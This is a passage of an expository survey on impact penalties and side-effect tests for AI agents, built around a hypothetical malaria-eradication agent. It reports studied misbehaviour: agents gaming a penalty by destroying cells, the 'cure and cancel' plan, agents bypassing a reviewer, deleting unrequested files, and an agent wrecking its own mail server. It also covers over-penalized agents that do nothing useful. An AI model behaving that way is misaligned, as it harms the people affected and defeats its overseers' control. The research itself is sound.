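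- **Screening.** Fewer federal decisions need a review. Johansson (2026), in *BAAJA and NEPA*, gives examples of activities that the Senate's bill would exclude, including certain pipeline work, geothermal tests and small infrastructure repairs costing less than $10 million.
- **Scope.** Agencies study only effects with a reasonably close causal link to the project. As Waters (2026), in *What NEPA reform could mean for habitat review*, described the bill shortly before it passed, they leave out speculative effects, effects separated by time or place, and those of other projects.
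- **Challenges.** The time limit for suing over energy projects falls from five years to 150 days, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026).

The law divided people who often agree. CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform bill* (2026) lists labour unions and the clean energy industry on one side, and environmental and tribal groups on the other. Supporters wanted faster and more predictable decisions for projects such as power lines. Sankar (2026), in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA*, argues that without effective remedies in court, nobody will be able to enforce the Act against an agency acting in bad faith. Enforcement matters more for NEPA than for most laws because NEPA guarantees only a procedure.

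*How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review* (Waters, 2026) describes an unresolved case, argued in October 2026, about whether renewing a hazardous-waste permit requires a review at all. A health authority would face a similar question if its agent were to continue under an old approval after the mosquitoes had changed.

### When the applicant is an agent

An agent can act much faster than officials can review. A railway takes years to build, so opponents have time to read the statement, sue and stop the work. An agent might send thousands of messages and orders in a day and finish a campaign before a 28-day review ended. The authority could approve whole types of action in advance, as US agencies do for most of their work, and save full assessments for the rest. It could also approve a campaign in stages, as the Forest Service did when it permitted a resort in principle and kept control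 over construction. But a list of pre-approved actions is a permitted-effects list, and has the same problems with gaps and loose wording.

The agent may also write its own assessment, as human developers often do. British developers prepare their environmental statements, and the White House council's guidance encourages US agencies to work from documents that applicants supply. This is tolerable when somebody else knows the subject well enough to object, as the state game department did when it disputed the deer forecast. A health authority that gets all its information about the district from the agent has no such critic. It could ask a second AI system for a forecast, but a system with similar training might make the same mistakes. Clinics and entomologists with their own data would be a better check.

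Finally, an agent may propose something that no assessor understands. When the Forest Service studied Sandy Butte, it could draw on its experience of permitting about 170 ski areas on federal land, but nobody has comparable experience with a newly engineered organism.

Both courts' rulings are risky guides here. The majority in Finch counted the emissions from burning the oil because people could estimate them, and suggested that officials might leave out effects that nobody can meaningfully estimate. American agencies may now leave out effects they consider speculative. These limits keep studies of steelworks and railways manageable, because assessors know roughly what kinds of harm such projects cause. For an organism that nobody can recall after its release, the authority would be safer with the opposite rule, under which the agent may not release it until independent assessors can estimate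 how far it will spread.

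## Testing agents on tasks that build or transform things

An impact assessment predicts what a project will change, but a designer can also run an agent in a simulation before deploying it and see what it does. But most experiments on conservative agents use tasks that change very little. In the Vase, Sushi and Box worlds, the agent moves one object or none, and the best result leaves nearly everything else as it was. An agent that treats every change as bad can do well there, so a good score doesn't show that the agent could separate a requested change from a side effect.

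A test for large requests needs a task that changes a lot and a score that counts unneeded changes but not the ones the principal asked for. The test also has to continue after the agent finishes, because the cure-and-cancel plan does its damage after malaria has ended, and a released organism keeps spreading for years.

### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a test with most of these features. The test uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell dies if it has fewer than two live neighbours or more than three. Adding or removing one cell can therefore make a pattern collapse or spread across the board.

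The agent moves around this grid and either builds patterns on blue squares, earning three points per live cell, or removes red cells, earning one point each. Fragile green patterns are nearby, but disturbing them does not change the agent's score. Some levels also contain spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

Wainwright and Eckersley scored the task and the side effects separately. After the agent stopped, they let the level run for another 1,000 steps and recorded how often each square held a green cell. They did the same for a copy of the level that no agent had touched. The side-effect score is the least work needed to turn one pattern of frequencies into the other, so shifting a green cell by one square counts less than destroying it. Averaging over many steps also keeps random variation from looking like a large impact, much as comparing probabilities does.

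During training, the agents received a simpler penalty of λ for each cell that differed from the starting state. Cells belonging to the agent's goals were exempt, which amounts to a short list of permitted effects. The table gives some of the results as percentages of the maximum possible.

| Task | λ | Task completed | Green side effects | Yellow side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 0 | 48 | 35 | – |
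| Build | 1 | 42 | 21 | – |
| Build | 2 | 27 | 13 | – |
| Remove | 0 | 76 | 27 | – |
| Remove | 1 | 70 | 19 | – |
| Remove | 2 | 53 | 10 | – |
| Remove, with spawners | 0 | 76 | 28 | 9 |
| Remove, with spawners | 0.5 | 70 | 23 | 91 |
| Remove, with spawners | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 11 |

Without spawners, a moderate penalty reduced side effects by about a third and slightly reduced the agent's task performance. With spawners, the penalty led the agent to destroy the yellow cells. The penalty measured change from the starting state, so every new yellow cell counted as a change, and the agent kept its penalty low by destroying them. (Random variation alone gives a yellow score of about 10.) A tester who looked only at the green cells would have seen the score improve from 28 to 23.

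SafeLife can't detect an agent that cancels benefits, though. A finished blue pattern has no further good effects to suppress, and the agent loses points if it undoes the pattern itself.

### Attainable utility in SafeLife

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested the attainable-utility penalty on four SafeLife tasks. The earlier gridworlds had dozens of states, while SafeLife has billions, so the researchers needed a new way to generate auxiliary goals. They let an agent wander at random for 100,000 steps and trained a network to compress its observations into a single number. Maximizing that number was the only auxiliary goal. They then trained the agent on its task with the usual penalty, slowly raising λ from 0.001 to 0.1.

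The next table compares the results with those of the same learning method without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build, few green patterns | 27.8% | Higher |
| Build, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Build, with spawners | 39% | 111% |
| Remove | About 75% | About the same |

The method reduced side effects least on the removal task. A cruder penalty, which counted changed cells, did much better there. Nothing in those levels changes unless the agent acts, so the number of changed cells is closely related to the damage to green patterns. In levels with spawners, the cruder penalty usually left the agent wandering without earning reward.

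Nobody has explained why attainable utility did so poorly on removal. Turner lists this as an open question in his post about the paper *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, since building among spawners looks much harder than removal. He also notes that results varied a lot between sets of levels, and the researchers tested agents on their training levels, so the differences between tasks may be partly luck.

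The penalized agents did worst on reward when building among more green patterns, where they took about 780 steps per level, compared with 472 for unpenalized agents. That is a discouraging sign for large requests, because a railway or a malaria campaign also has to work around many things that people want to keep.

Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, used SafeLife to test whether caution learned on one task carries over to another. They trained one agent only to avoid side effects, and a second to do the task while being penalized for actions the first would be unlikely to choose. A safety agent trained on removal tasks could guide an agent on building tasks without further training, and the results were competitive with the simple penalty from the original SafeLife paper. But agents with few side effects often achieved little on the task,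 and the researchers reported the settings they judged to best balance task performance and side effects.

All these results date from 2019 and 2020 and concern small networks trained from scratch on one game. Newer tests mostly use language models, and *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) cites SafeLife as a forerunner.

### A house in a Minecraft village

The BASALT competition, which Rohin Shah and colleagues launched in 2021, set agents four tasks in the video game Minecraft: find a cave, make a waterfall, build an animal pen in a village, and build a house in a village. The tasks had no reward function, because a program can't easily judge, for example, whether a house suits its village. For the house, an agent had 12 minutes to build in the local style, on a suitable site, without harming the village.

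Human judges watched videos of two agents attempting the same task and chose the agent that did better. The organisers turned these choices into ratings, much as chess federations rate players from their wins and losses. In the 2022 contest, human players rated well above the best submitted agents.

A single verdict on each pair combines the quality of the house with the damage to the village. An agent that builds a handsome house with stone from its neighbours' walls might beat one that builds an ugly house and damages nothing. It would be better to ask the judges about the house and the village separately, though they may still disagree.

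Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, had people compare plans for repairing damage that an agent had done on a computer. The judges rated each plan on eight qualities, including whether the repair would cause new harm, and then chose the better plan. Two people judged each of 130 pairs, and their agreement was only 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers took this as a sign that good repair depends on whose interests come first. People judging a village house may agree more often, but a tester shouldn't rely on one judge per run.

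### Paying to avoid harm

HarvestBench measures how much fuel a language model will use to avoid a side effect. The model directs two tractors harvesting corn, while an autopilot steers. When a rock, a hay bale or an animal blocks the way, the autopilot stops and the model chooses whether to drive over the obstacle, swerve around it or take a long detour. Driving over an animal uses no extra fuel, while swerving usually uses 2 units from a tank that held 208 in one example. The amount of fuel a model will use to spare an animal corresponds to λ, except that the tester infers it from the model's behaviour instead of setting it.

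Across 7,201 decisions, the nine models killed the animal in anywhere from 0.4% of encounters (GPT-5.6 Terra) to 98.8% (GPT-4o mini). Every model avoided nearly all the rocks, which damage the tractor, so misunderstanding the controls doesn't explain the animals' deaths. Terra also harvested the most corn, so sparing the animals hardly interfered with the task.

The instructions mattered more than the choice of model. When one version told the models that their team would be scored on its morality, without defining the word, five of the six reasoning models killed less than 6% of the time. When Brazilek and colleagues removed that part, all six killed more than 84% of the time. Even with the moral instruction in place, adding four lines about how the tractor works raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate from 3% to 18% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 4% to 39%. Irrelevant text of the same length made no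 difference. A real campaign's instructions would contain far more operating detail than four lines, so a tester should try several wordings of a request.

Counting every encounter in this test can also mislead, because a model that spares an animal meets it again on the next trip. Models that tended to spare animals had 24 to 30 encounters per shift, while those that tended not to had 5 or 6. Brazilek and colleagues recalculated the rates without repeat encounters, and no model's rate changed by more than 5.5 percentage points.

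### Favours that harm a third party

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) tested whether a penalty can reduce harm without stopping useful work. Two agents, Alice and Bob, share a codebase, and Alice needs a change to a file that only Bob may edit. A reviewer is supposed to approve such changes but is unavailable. Bob can make the edit anyway, as a favour. In the tasks used for this experiment, the obvious edit breaks a service belonging to an absent team, but a safe edit always exists.

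Without a penalty, Bob did the favour in 77.5% of tasks, and 43.9% of those favours harmed the absent team. When the researchers penalized harmful favours, the two figures fell to 70.5% and 24.1%. When they instead told the agents which edit had broken which test, without any penalty, Bob did the favour in 87% of tasks, and 20.7% of those favours were harmful. Each condition had 200 tasks, so Bob did 68 harmful favours without a penalty, 34 with the penalty, and 36 when the agents were told which edits had broken which tests.

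| Condition | Favours | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 155 | 68 | 87 |
| Penalty for harm | 141 | 34 | 107 |
| Feedback on the cause | 174 | 36 | 138 |

With the penalty, the agents did 20 more harmless favours, even though they did fewer favours overall. The total alone would suggest that the penalty made the agents safer by making them less helpful, so harmless favours need to be counted separately. Feedback worked even better, presumably because it helped the agents find the safe edit, whereas the penalty also made them less willing to edit at all. The experiment used one model, GPT-6 Luna, and even the harmless favours bypassed the reviewer.

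### Unrequested changes to code

Software is convenient for testing larger changes because a tester can copy a whole project, run an agent on the copy and compare every file afterwards. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) did this with about 7,400 tasks, some of which require changes in several places, such as moving a function to a new file and updating every other file that uses it. It scored 11 kinds of misbehaviour separately. On file-management tasks, the worst combination of agent and model changed unrelated files in 21.5% of cases, and another combination deleted files it hadn't been asked to delete in 24%. Giving agents guidelines and purpose-built editing tools reduced average misbehaviour by 52% in one agent and 32% in another, and both completed more of their tasks. These agents ran on older models such as GPT-5.

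An agent can pass every test of the requested feature and still change too much. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) found that successful runs by Qwen models often changed more than the reference solution did, while larger Claude models more often kept to its scope.

An outdated request can also cause a large change. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), projects contained an instruction file that no longer matched the code. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, rewrote the code to fit the file in 20 of 80 runs. Those runs removed a median of 198 lines, and in 17 of them the project's original tests then failed. Adding one sentence to the instructions stopped the rewriting completely. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, never rewrote code to fit the file, with or without the added sentence.

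The tester also has to decide how much to tell the agent. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless requests, such as tidying up a folder containing some rubbish and an old file with the only copy of a database password. When the request spelled out what the agent was allowed to do, Claude Code never went beyond it. When the researchers removed that statement and changed nothing else, it overstepped in 17.1% of runs. A test that includes the list of permitted effects in the request measures whether the agent can follow a list, but gives little evidence of what it will do when the list has gaps.

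Qu and colleagues also checked that each of their 500 scenarios could be used to distinguish careful agents from careless ones. They ran scripted cautious, moderate and reckless behaviour through each candidate scenario, and kept it only if the reckless script took more out-of-bounds actions than the cautious one. A test of how agents handle large requests needs the same check. If even the most careful plan for ending malaria scored badly, the test would reward agents for refusing the task.

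Counting unwanted changes by hand takes time, but labelling an agent's tools can help. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) labelled every tool in a simulated office by whether it only reads information, makes a change that someone can correct, or makes a change that nobody can take back. Sending an email falls in the last group, because the recipient may already have read it. A program can then replay a run and count the irreversible actions that the user never confirmed, without needing a human or another model to judge them.

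### A test with three runs

A tester can combine these methods by running the same agent in a simulation three times, once with the task, once with no task and once with the task already done. For example, the tester first asks the agent to end malaria in a simulated district and keeps the simulation running for some years after the agent finishes. In the second run, the agent has the same penalty but receives no request. In the third, the tester removes the malaria parasite from the district before making the same request.

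The tester also simulates the district twice with the agent switched off, once with malaria and once with the parasite removed. The difference between these two districts shows what ending malaria does by itself, which in the worked example is the 50 units of welcome change. The first run can then receive three scores:

- Requested change is how far the agent reduced malaria.
- Cancelled benefits are the welcome changes that should have followed from that reduction but are missing.
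- Other change is anything that ending malaria doesn't account for.

| Plan | Requested change (task reward) | Cancelled benefits | Other change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nets and medicine | 90 | 0 | 5 |
| Self-spreading organism | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Cure and cancel | 90 | 40 | 10 |

A combined score would hide the problem, because penalizing total distance from the untouched district would rank cure and cancel above nets and medicine. Penalizing only other change, with λ at 1, would correctly rank nets and medicine first, but by just 5 units.

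The run with no task tests for interference, because the agent should leave the district alone. A run like this would probably have exposed the SafeLife agents that destroyed yellow cells.

When the task is already done, the agent should notice and stop. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 200 software bugs that someone had already fixed. The agents made needless changes to working code in 35% to 65% of cases. Some never checked whether the bug still existed, and others found that it was gone and edited the code anyway.

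Agents told to reproduce the bug first, and to change nothing if it was gone, were much better at leaving fixed code alone. GPT-5.4 mini did so 88.5% of the time, up from 60.5%. But when a bug was only partly or wrongly fixed, the same instruction raised the rate at which the model wrongly left the code alone from 77.3% to 93.6%. A malaria test should therefore include a version in which the disease has already gone from three of the six groups of villages, to see whether the agent finishes the job in the other three.

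The third run can't replace the first. An agent that compares the world with inaction from the start will pass the third run, because its baseline already includes the end of malaria, but it may still cancel the benefits when it ends malaria itself. An agent that compares the world with its starting state can fail the third run even though it has nothing to do, because deaths begin to fall once the parasite disappears and the agent has a reason to hold them at their starting level.

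The designer shouldn't train the agent on these scores. Wainwright and Eckersley warn that an agent trained and tested on the same measure may learn to satisfy the measure without becoming safer in general. The tester should also repeat each run many times to allow for chance.

All this requires little more than three copies of the code for a software project, but for a district it requires a simulation that predicts births, incomes and insect numbers well enough to show what the agent changed. The tester must also sort the consequences of ending malaria into welcome and unwelcome ones. For example, if the larger population causes a water shortage, an agent that relieves it shouldn't lose points as if it had cancelled a benefit.

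## How much knowledge of human values these choices need

Sorting the consequences of ending malaria into welcome and unwelcome ones requires knowing what people value. An impact penalty was attractive because it seemed to make that knowledge unnecessary. Several researchers have argued that the approach therefore brings back the problem of specifying human values, which it was meant to avoid.

### The case that values are unavoidable

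A category is value-laden if you have to know what people care about to tell what belongs in it. "Too heavy for a present" is value-laden, while "heavier than a kilogram" is not. On Arbital, Yudkowsky finds two value-laden boundaries in the design of a conservative agent, one between variables that matter and those that don't, and another between acceptable further effects and bad ones, as with the pink cars. If the agent has to detect the difference between acceptable and bad effects directly, "low impact" loses the simplicity that made it look like an easier target than "low badness". Yudkowsky leaves open whether someone could draw the same line in a value-neutral way.

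Lindner and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by splitting what the designer wants into two rewards, one for the task and one for how the agent should treat its surroundings, whatever the task is. The second reward is much harder to write, and an impact penalty is a rough substitute for it. The substitute makes sense where people have already arranged things to suit themselves, because most large changes would then be for the worse. But a penalty based on size counts every change as bad, including changes that a full reward would count as good or neutral, which is why the agent in the chemical plant preferred poison to oxygen.

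They also give a general formula that covers both relative reachability and attainable utility:

d = Σ wₓ · f(Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s))

Each x is a source of value, such as an auxiliary goal. Vₓ is the value of a state according to x, wₓ is the weight of x, and f determines whether gains count as well as losses. A designer can express values by choosing the goals and their weights.

Giving every goal the same weight isn't neutral, because the penalties depend on how the designer divides values into goals. Suppose one malaria plan lowers the agent's score on a health goal by 4, and another lowers its score on a farming goal by 6. With one goal of each kind, the deviations are 4/2 = 2 and 6/2 = 3, so the plan that harms farming incurs the larger penalty. If the designer replaces the health goal with separate goals for children and adults, and the first plan lowers both scores by 4, the deviations become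 8/3 (about 2.7) and 6/3 = 2. The plan that harms health now incurs the larger penalty, although neither plan has changed.

In March 2019, Rohin Shah described a conflict between three aims: designers would like an impact measure that doesn't depend on human values, prevents every catastrophe and leaves the AI able to do useful things. Shah expected a strong trade-off between usefulness and the other two aims that researchers had not yet dealt with. The passage appears among the answers to *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, a question Alex Turner posted on the forum LessWrong that year.

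Choosing λ for the malaria plans also takes knowledge of human values. With the stepwise baseline, nets and medicine scored highest for any λ between 0.18 and 1.64, even though the penalty covered every change. But the organism scores highest just below that range, and a designer can only know to choose a higher λ by knowing that the organism would be a disaster. It also helped that the disastrous plan caused more change than the good one, which isn't always the case.

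Daniel Filan's answer to Turner's question goes further. Any computer that does important work also alters the weather, who meets whom and which children are born. A measure that ignored these effects but still registered what matters would need to describe the world much as people do when they judge it. Filan suspected that developing such a measure would take about as much human input as learning people's values, in which case designers could learn the values instead and drop the penalty. He called this "more of an impression than a belief".

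Naiff and Goel repeat an extreme example of the same difficulty, in which an AI's work slightly unbalances the Earth and noticeably shifts the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If impact is measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone would have a trivial impact in comparison.

### Penalties that seem to work without values

The main evidence that these choices need little knowledge of human values comes from tests with random auxiliary goals. The goals in *Conservative Agency* contained no information about what the designers wanted, yet five were enough to make a gridworld agent avoid side effects. In SafeLife, a much larger environment, Turner and colleagues needed only one.

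Turner and colleagues explain this by noting that many goals depend on the same things. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that requires a clean factory floor, and a broken machine interferes with every product it could have made. If goals were unrelated, a designer would have to generate an enormous number of them before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects".

However, someone has already chosen what a gridworld contains. It has little besides the agent, some walls and a few objects, so almost any random goal depends on those objects. Answering Turner's question, Victoria Krakovna expected that random goals in the real world would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules. Limiting the agent's senses to what people can perceive would keep the molecules out of these goals, but it could also hide a poisonous gas from the agent. Krakovna thought it might be impossible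 to design a measure that is both useful and truly value-free.

Krakovna didn't consider this a serious objection, because an impact measure is worth having if it is easier to design than a complete account of human values. A set of auxiliary goals that covers a broad sample of what people care about might be enough.

Wei Dai, another contributor, noted that attainable utility seems intended only to prevent catastrophic side effects. People might accept smaller harms from an AI that reduced the risk of human extinction, but not from one that invented a better widget. A malaria campaign falls in between. The authority would accept some damage to save lives, but it would still want to know whether the campaign would ruin the district's fisheries.

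*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) gives a mathematical reason to think an agent can be safe without knowing what things are worth. In its model, people care about many attributes of the world, but the agent's goal includes only some of them. As the agent pursues its goal, it uses up the others until the losses outweigh the gains. This can't happen if the agent has to keep every attribute left out of its goal constant, and the designer doesn't need to know the value of any of those attributes.

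The paper acknowledges that it is hard to hold a large and unknown set of attributes constant. Large requests add another difficulty. Ending malaria, for example, changes population size, school attendance and demand for land, so an agent that follows the rule can't end malaria if the authority mentions none of these.

### Inferring preferences from the present state

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, proposed a source of information about values that takes almost no extra effort to collect. People act in the world long before an agent arrives, so the state they leave it in is evidence of what they want. In one example, Alice tells a robot to go to a door and forgets to mention a vase in the middle of the room. Alice has been walking around the room and the vase is still intact, so the robot can infer that she avoids breaking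 it.

Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times, and half of the equally quick routes go through the vase. The vase would have had a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving if she didn't care about it, but would almost certainly have survived if she did, so finding it intact is strong evidence that she cared. The carpet provides no such evidence, because it looks the same whether or not she minds walking on it.

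The method applies this reasoning to every possible set of preferences, θ. It assumes that Alice usually picks the better action, but not always, and looks for the θ that makes the present state, s₀, most likely:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(path | θ)

The sum covers every path by which Alice could have reached s₀. The robot then maximises a weighted sum of the inferred preferences and the task reward. Shah and colleagues compared this method with two impact penalties in small gridworlds.

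| What the robot should do | Penalty on changed features | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk around a vase | Does so | Does so | Does so |
| Leave a moving toy train alone | Breaks the train | Does so | Does so |
| Pick apples without being told to | Doesn't | Doesn't | Does so |
| Put a battery in the train without being told to | Doesn't | Doesn't | Does so |
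| Walk around a vase that Alice never went near | Does so | Does so | Breaks the vase |

The battery test is the most relevant to large requests because it involves a change that people want. The train stops after ten steps without a new battery, and used batteries cannot be recovered. Both penalties counted taking a battery as a side effect, so the robot let the train stop. With inferred preferences, the robot took into account that one battery was already missing and the train was still running, so it delivered the other battery.

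In the last test, Alice had no reason to go near the vase, so its survival was no evidence that she had taken care to avoid it. The robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started. It then considered routes that would have taken her past the vase, and it walked around the vase on its own route.

Krakovna cited this method as a measure that uses information about values but is probably easier to build than a full account of them. It still needs a model of how the world works and a hand-written list of features. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) partly extended this work beyond gridworlds by training neural networks to describe states and work backwards from them. Their algorithm could reproduce a simulated robot's skill after seeing a single state.

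Shah and colleagues acknowledge the method's main weakness for large requests, which is that the inferred preferences usually favour keeping things as they are, while the task calls for change. In the apple test, the method did worse when it assumed that Alice had been active for much longer than she had, because if she had collected only two apples in 100 steps, she couldn't have wanted them very much. Similarly, an agent might infer that people in a district where malaria has persisted for a century don't much mind it, unless the agent knows how little they could do about it.

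The method also misses preferences that people never had to act on, such as wanting oxygen in the air. It seems better suited to finding side effects than to judging the intended effect. If people maintain their wells, fences and fishponds, an agent has good evidence that a malaria campaign shouldn't damage them. Shah and colleagues suggest that when the inferred preferences conflict with the request, the robot could tell Alice and ask her what to do.

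### Twenty answers or a million

A single task involves only a small part of what people value. Suppose a malaria campaign could have 20 kinds of effect, each of which either happens or doesn't. To write a permitted-effects list, the authority answers yes or no 20 times. But the 20 effects can combine in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways. Ranking all these outcomes by comparing two at a time would take more than 19 million comparisons, even with the most efficient method. At ten seconds each, one person working without a break would need over six years.

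Most of this saving comes from the agent's assumption that a combination of effects is acceptable whenever the list permits each effect in it. If the authority made a similar assumption for the ranking, that each effect adds or subtracts a fixed amount of value whatever else happens, it would need to supply only 20 numbers. The agent could then rank all the outcomes by adding up the numbers for the effects in each one. Without any such assumption, the authority would have to give 1,048,576 answers just to say whether each outcome is acceptable.

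The assumption fails when effects interact. People who grow up with malaria develop partial immunity, which fades once they stop catching it. The authority might permit this loss of immunity because clinics can treat anyone who falls ill. It might also permit the clinics to close because a small outbreak would be manageable while most adults were still partly immune. But if both happen and malaria returns from a neighbouring district, many people will become seriously ill with no clinic to treat them.

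*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) suggests that such interactions are normal. Realistic decisions depend on a vast number of variables whose effects nobody can assess separately, so a simple measure of value leaves out countless unstated conditions.

The authority can check for some interactions without much more work. If it permits 12 of the 20 effects, it has 66 pairs to check, for a total of 86 questions. Checking every group of three adds another 220. The authority can also skip combinations that no plan would produce. If there are only four plans to choose from, it has at most four combinations to judge, provided that someone can predict each plan's effects.

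Naiff and Goel give further reasons to think that learning what counts as impact is easier than learning everything people value. If the agent overestimates the impact of an action, it merely does less than it could. The measure can also use substitutes for what people care about. Few people value the moon for its own sake, but its disappearance would affect so many other things that it could reasonably count as a large impact. People also agree more about which changes are big than about which are good. They write that Gandhi and Hitler would both have considered the invasion of Poland impactful. Where people disagree about the size of an impact, the designer can take the highest estimate.

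These arguments are weaker for large requests. Suppose most people put the impact of ending malaria at 50, but a seller of malaria drugs puts it at 80. An agent that uses the highest estimate is more likely to do nothing. People may well agree that ending malaria is a big change, but the agent needs to know whether they want it.

### What the arguments support

Discussions of this problem often combine three claims: designing a conservative agent requires some knowledge of human values, it requires complete knowledge of them, and the agent itself must have this knowledge.

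The arguments from Yudkowsky, Lindner and colleagues, and Shah support the claim that some knowledge of human values is necessary, and they seem right for large requests. In the malaria example, the authority always had to make a judgement, whether in the list, the cap or the choice of λ. The tests with random goals are better evidence that a designer can avoid such judgements when the task is small and someone has already chosen sensible variables.

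None of these arguments shows that the designer needs to know everything people value. Filan's answer comes closest, but he offered it tentatively. Interactions between effects also give some support to that claim, because in the worst case someone has to judge every combination. But the authority can decide that deaths should fall and rivers should stay clean without knowing how its people would weigh music against sport.

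Another answer to Turner's question is that dividing a problem into two parts helps only if the parts don't depend on each other. A short list of permitted effects saves very little work if a designer can't write a good one without first working out how to describe human values in general.

The agent may not need this knowledge itself. The officials who studied the ski resort could predict a smaller deer herd and leave someone else to decide whether that was acceptable. Similarly, Lindner and colleagues suggest that when a plan has both a high reward and a high impact penalty, the agent could ask the designer for feedback instead of subtracting the penalty from the reward. The impact measure then has to identify what to ask about, but the agent doesn't need to know the answer. The best argument for giving the agent this knowledge is that people can check only a limited number of effects,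 and a fast agent could cause far more.

Today's language models already know a lot about human values from what people have written, but a model that knows what people value won't necessarily act on it. Some tests record only what models say about animals, whereas in HarvestBench a model can avoid a harm that the task never mentions only by using extra fuel. Brazilek and colleagues conclude that a model's preferences about animals and what it will give up to avoid harming them appear to be different things, so testers should measure what it will give up separately.

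Knowing human values also doesn't help an agent that fails to predict the effects of its actions. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that destroyed its own mail server to protect a secret for someone other than its owner, without realising that its owner would lose access to email too. The paper compares this to the frame problem and notes that the agent could have taken a much milder step, such as asking the other person to change a password.

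The agent also faced a conflict between obeying its owner and protecting the other person's secret. The paper asks who should define an agent's values in such cases and says it has no answer. A similar conflict could arise in the malaria district if the health authority wanted to drain a pond that several families fished in. The agent could know exactly what both sides wanted and still not know whose wishes should prevail.
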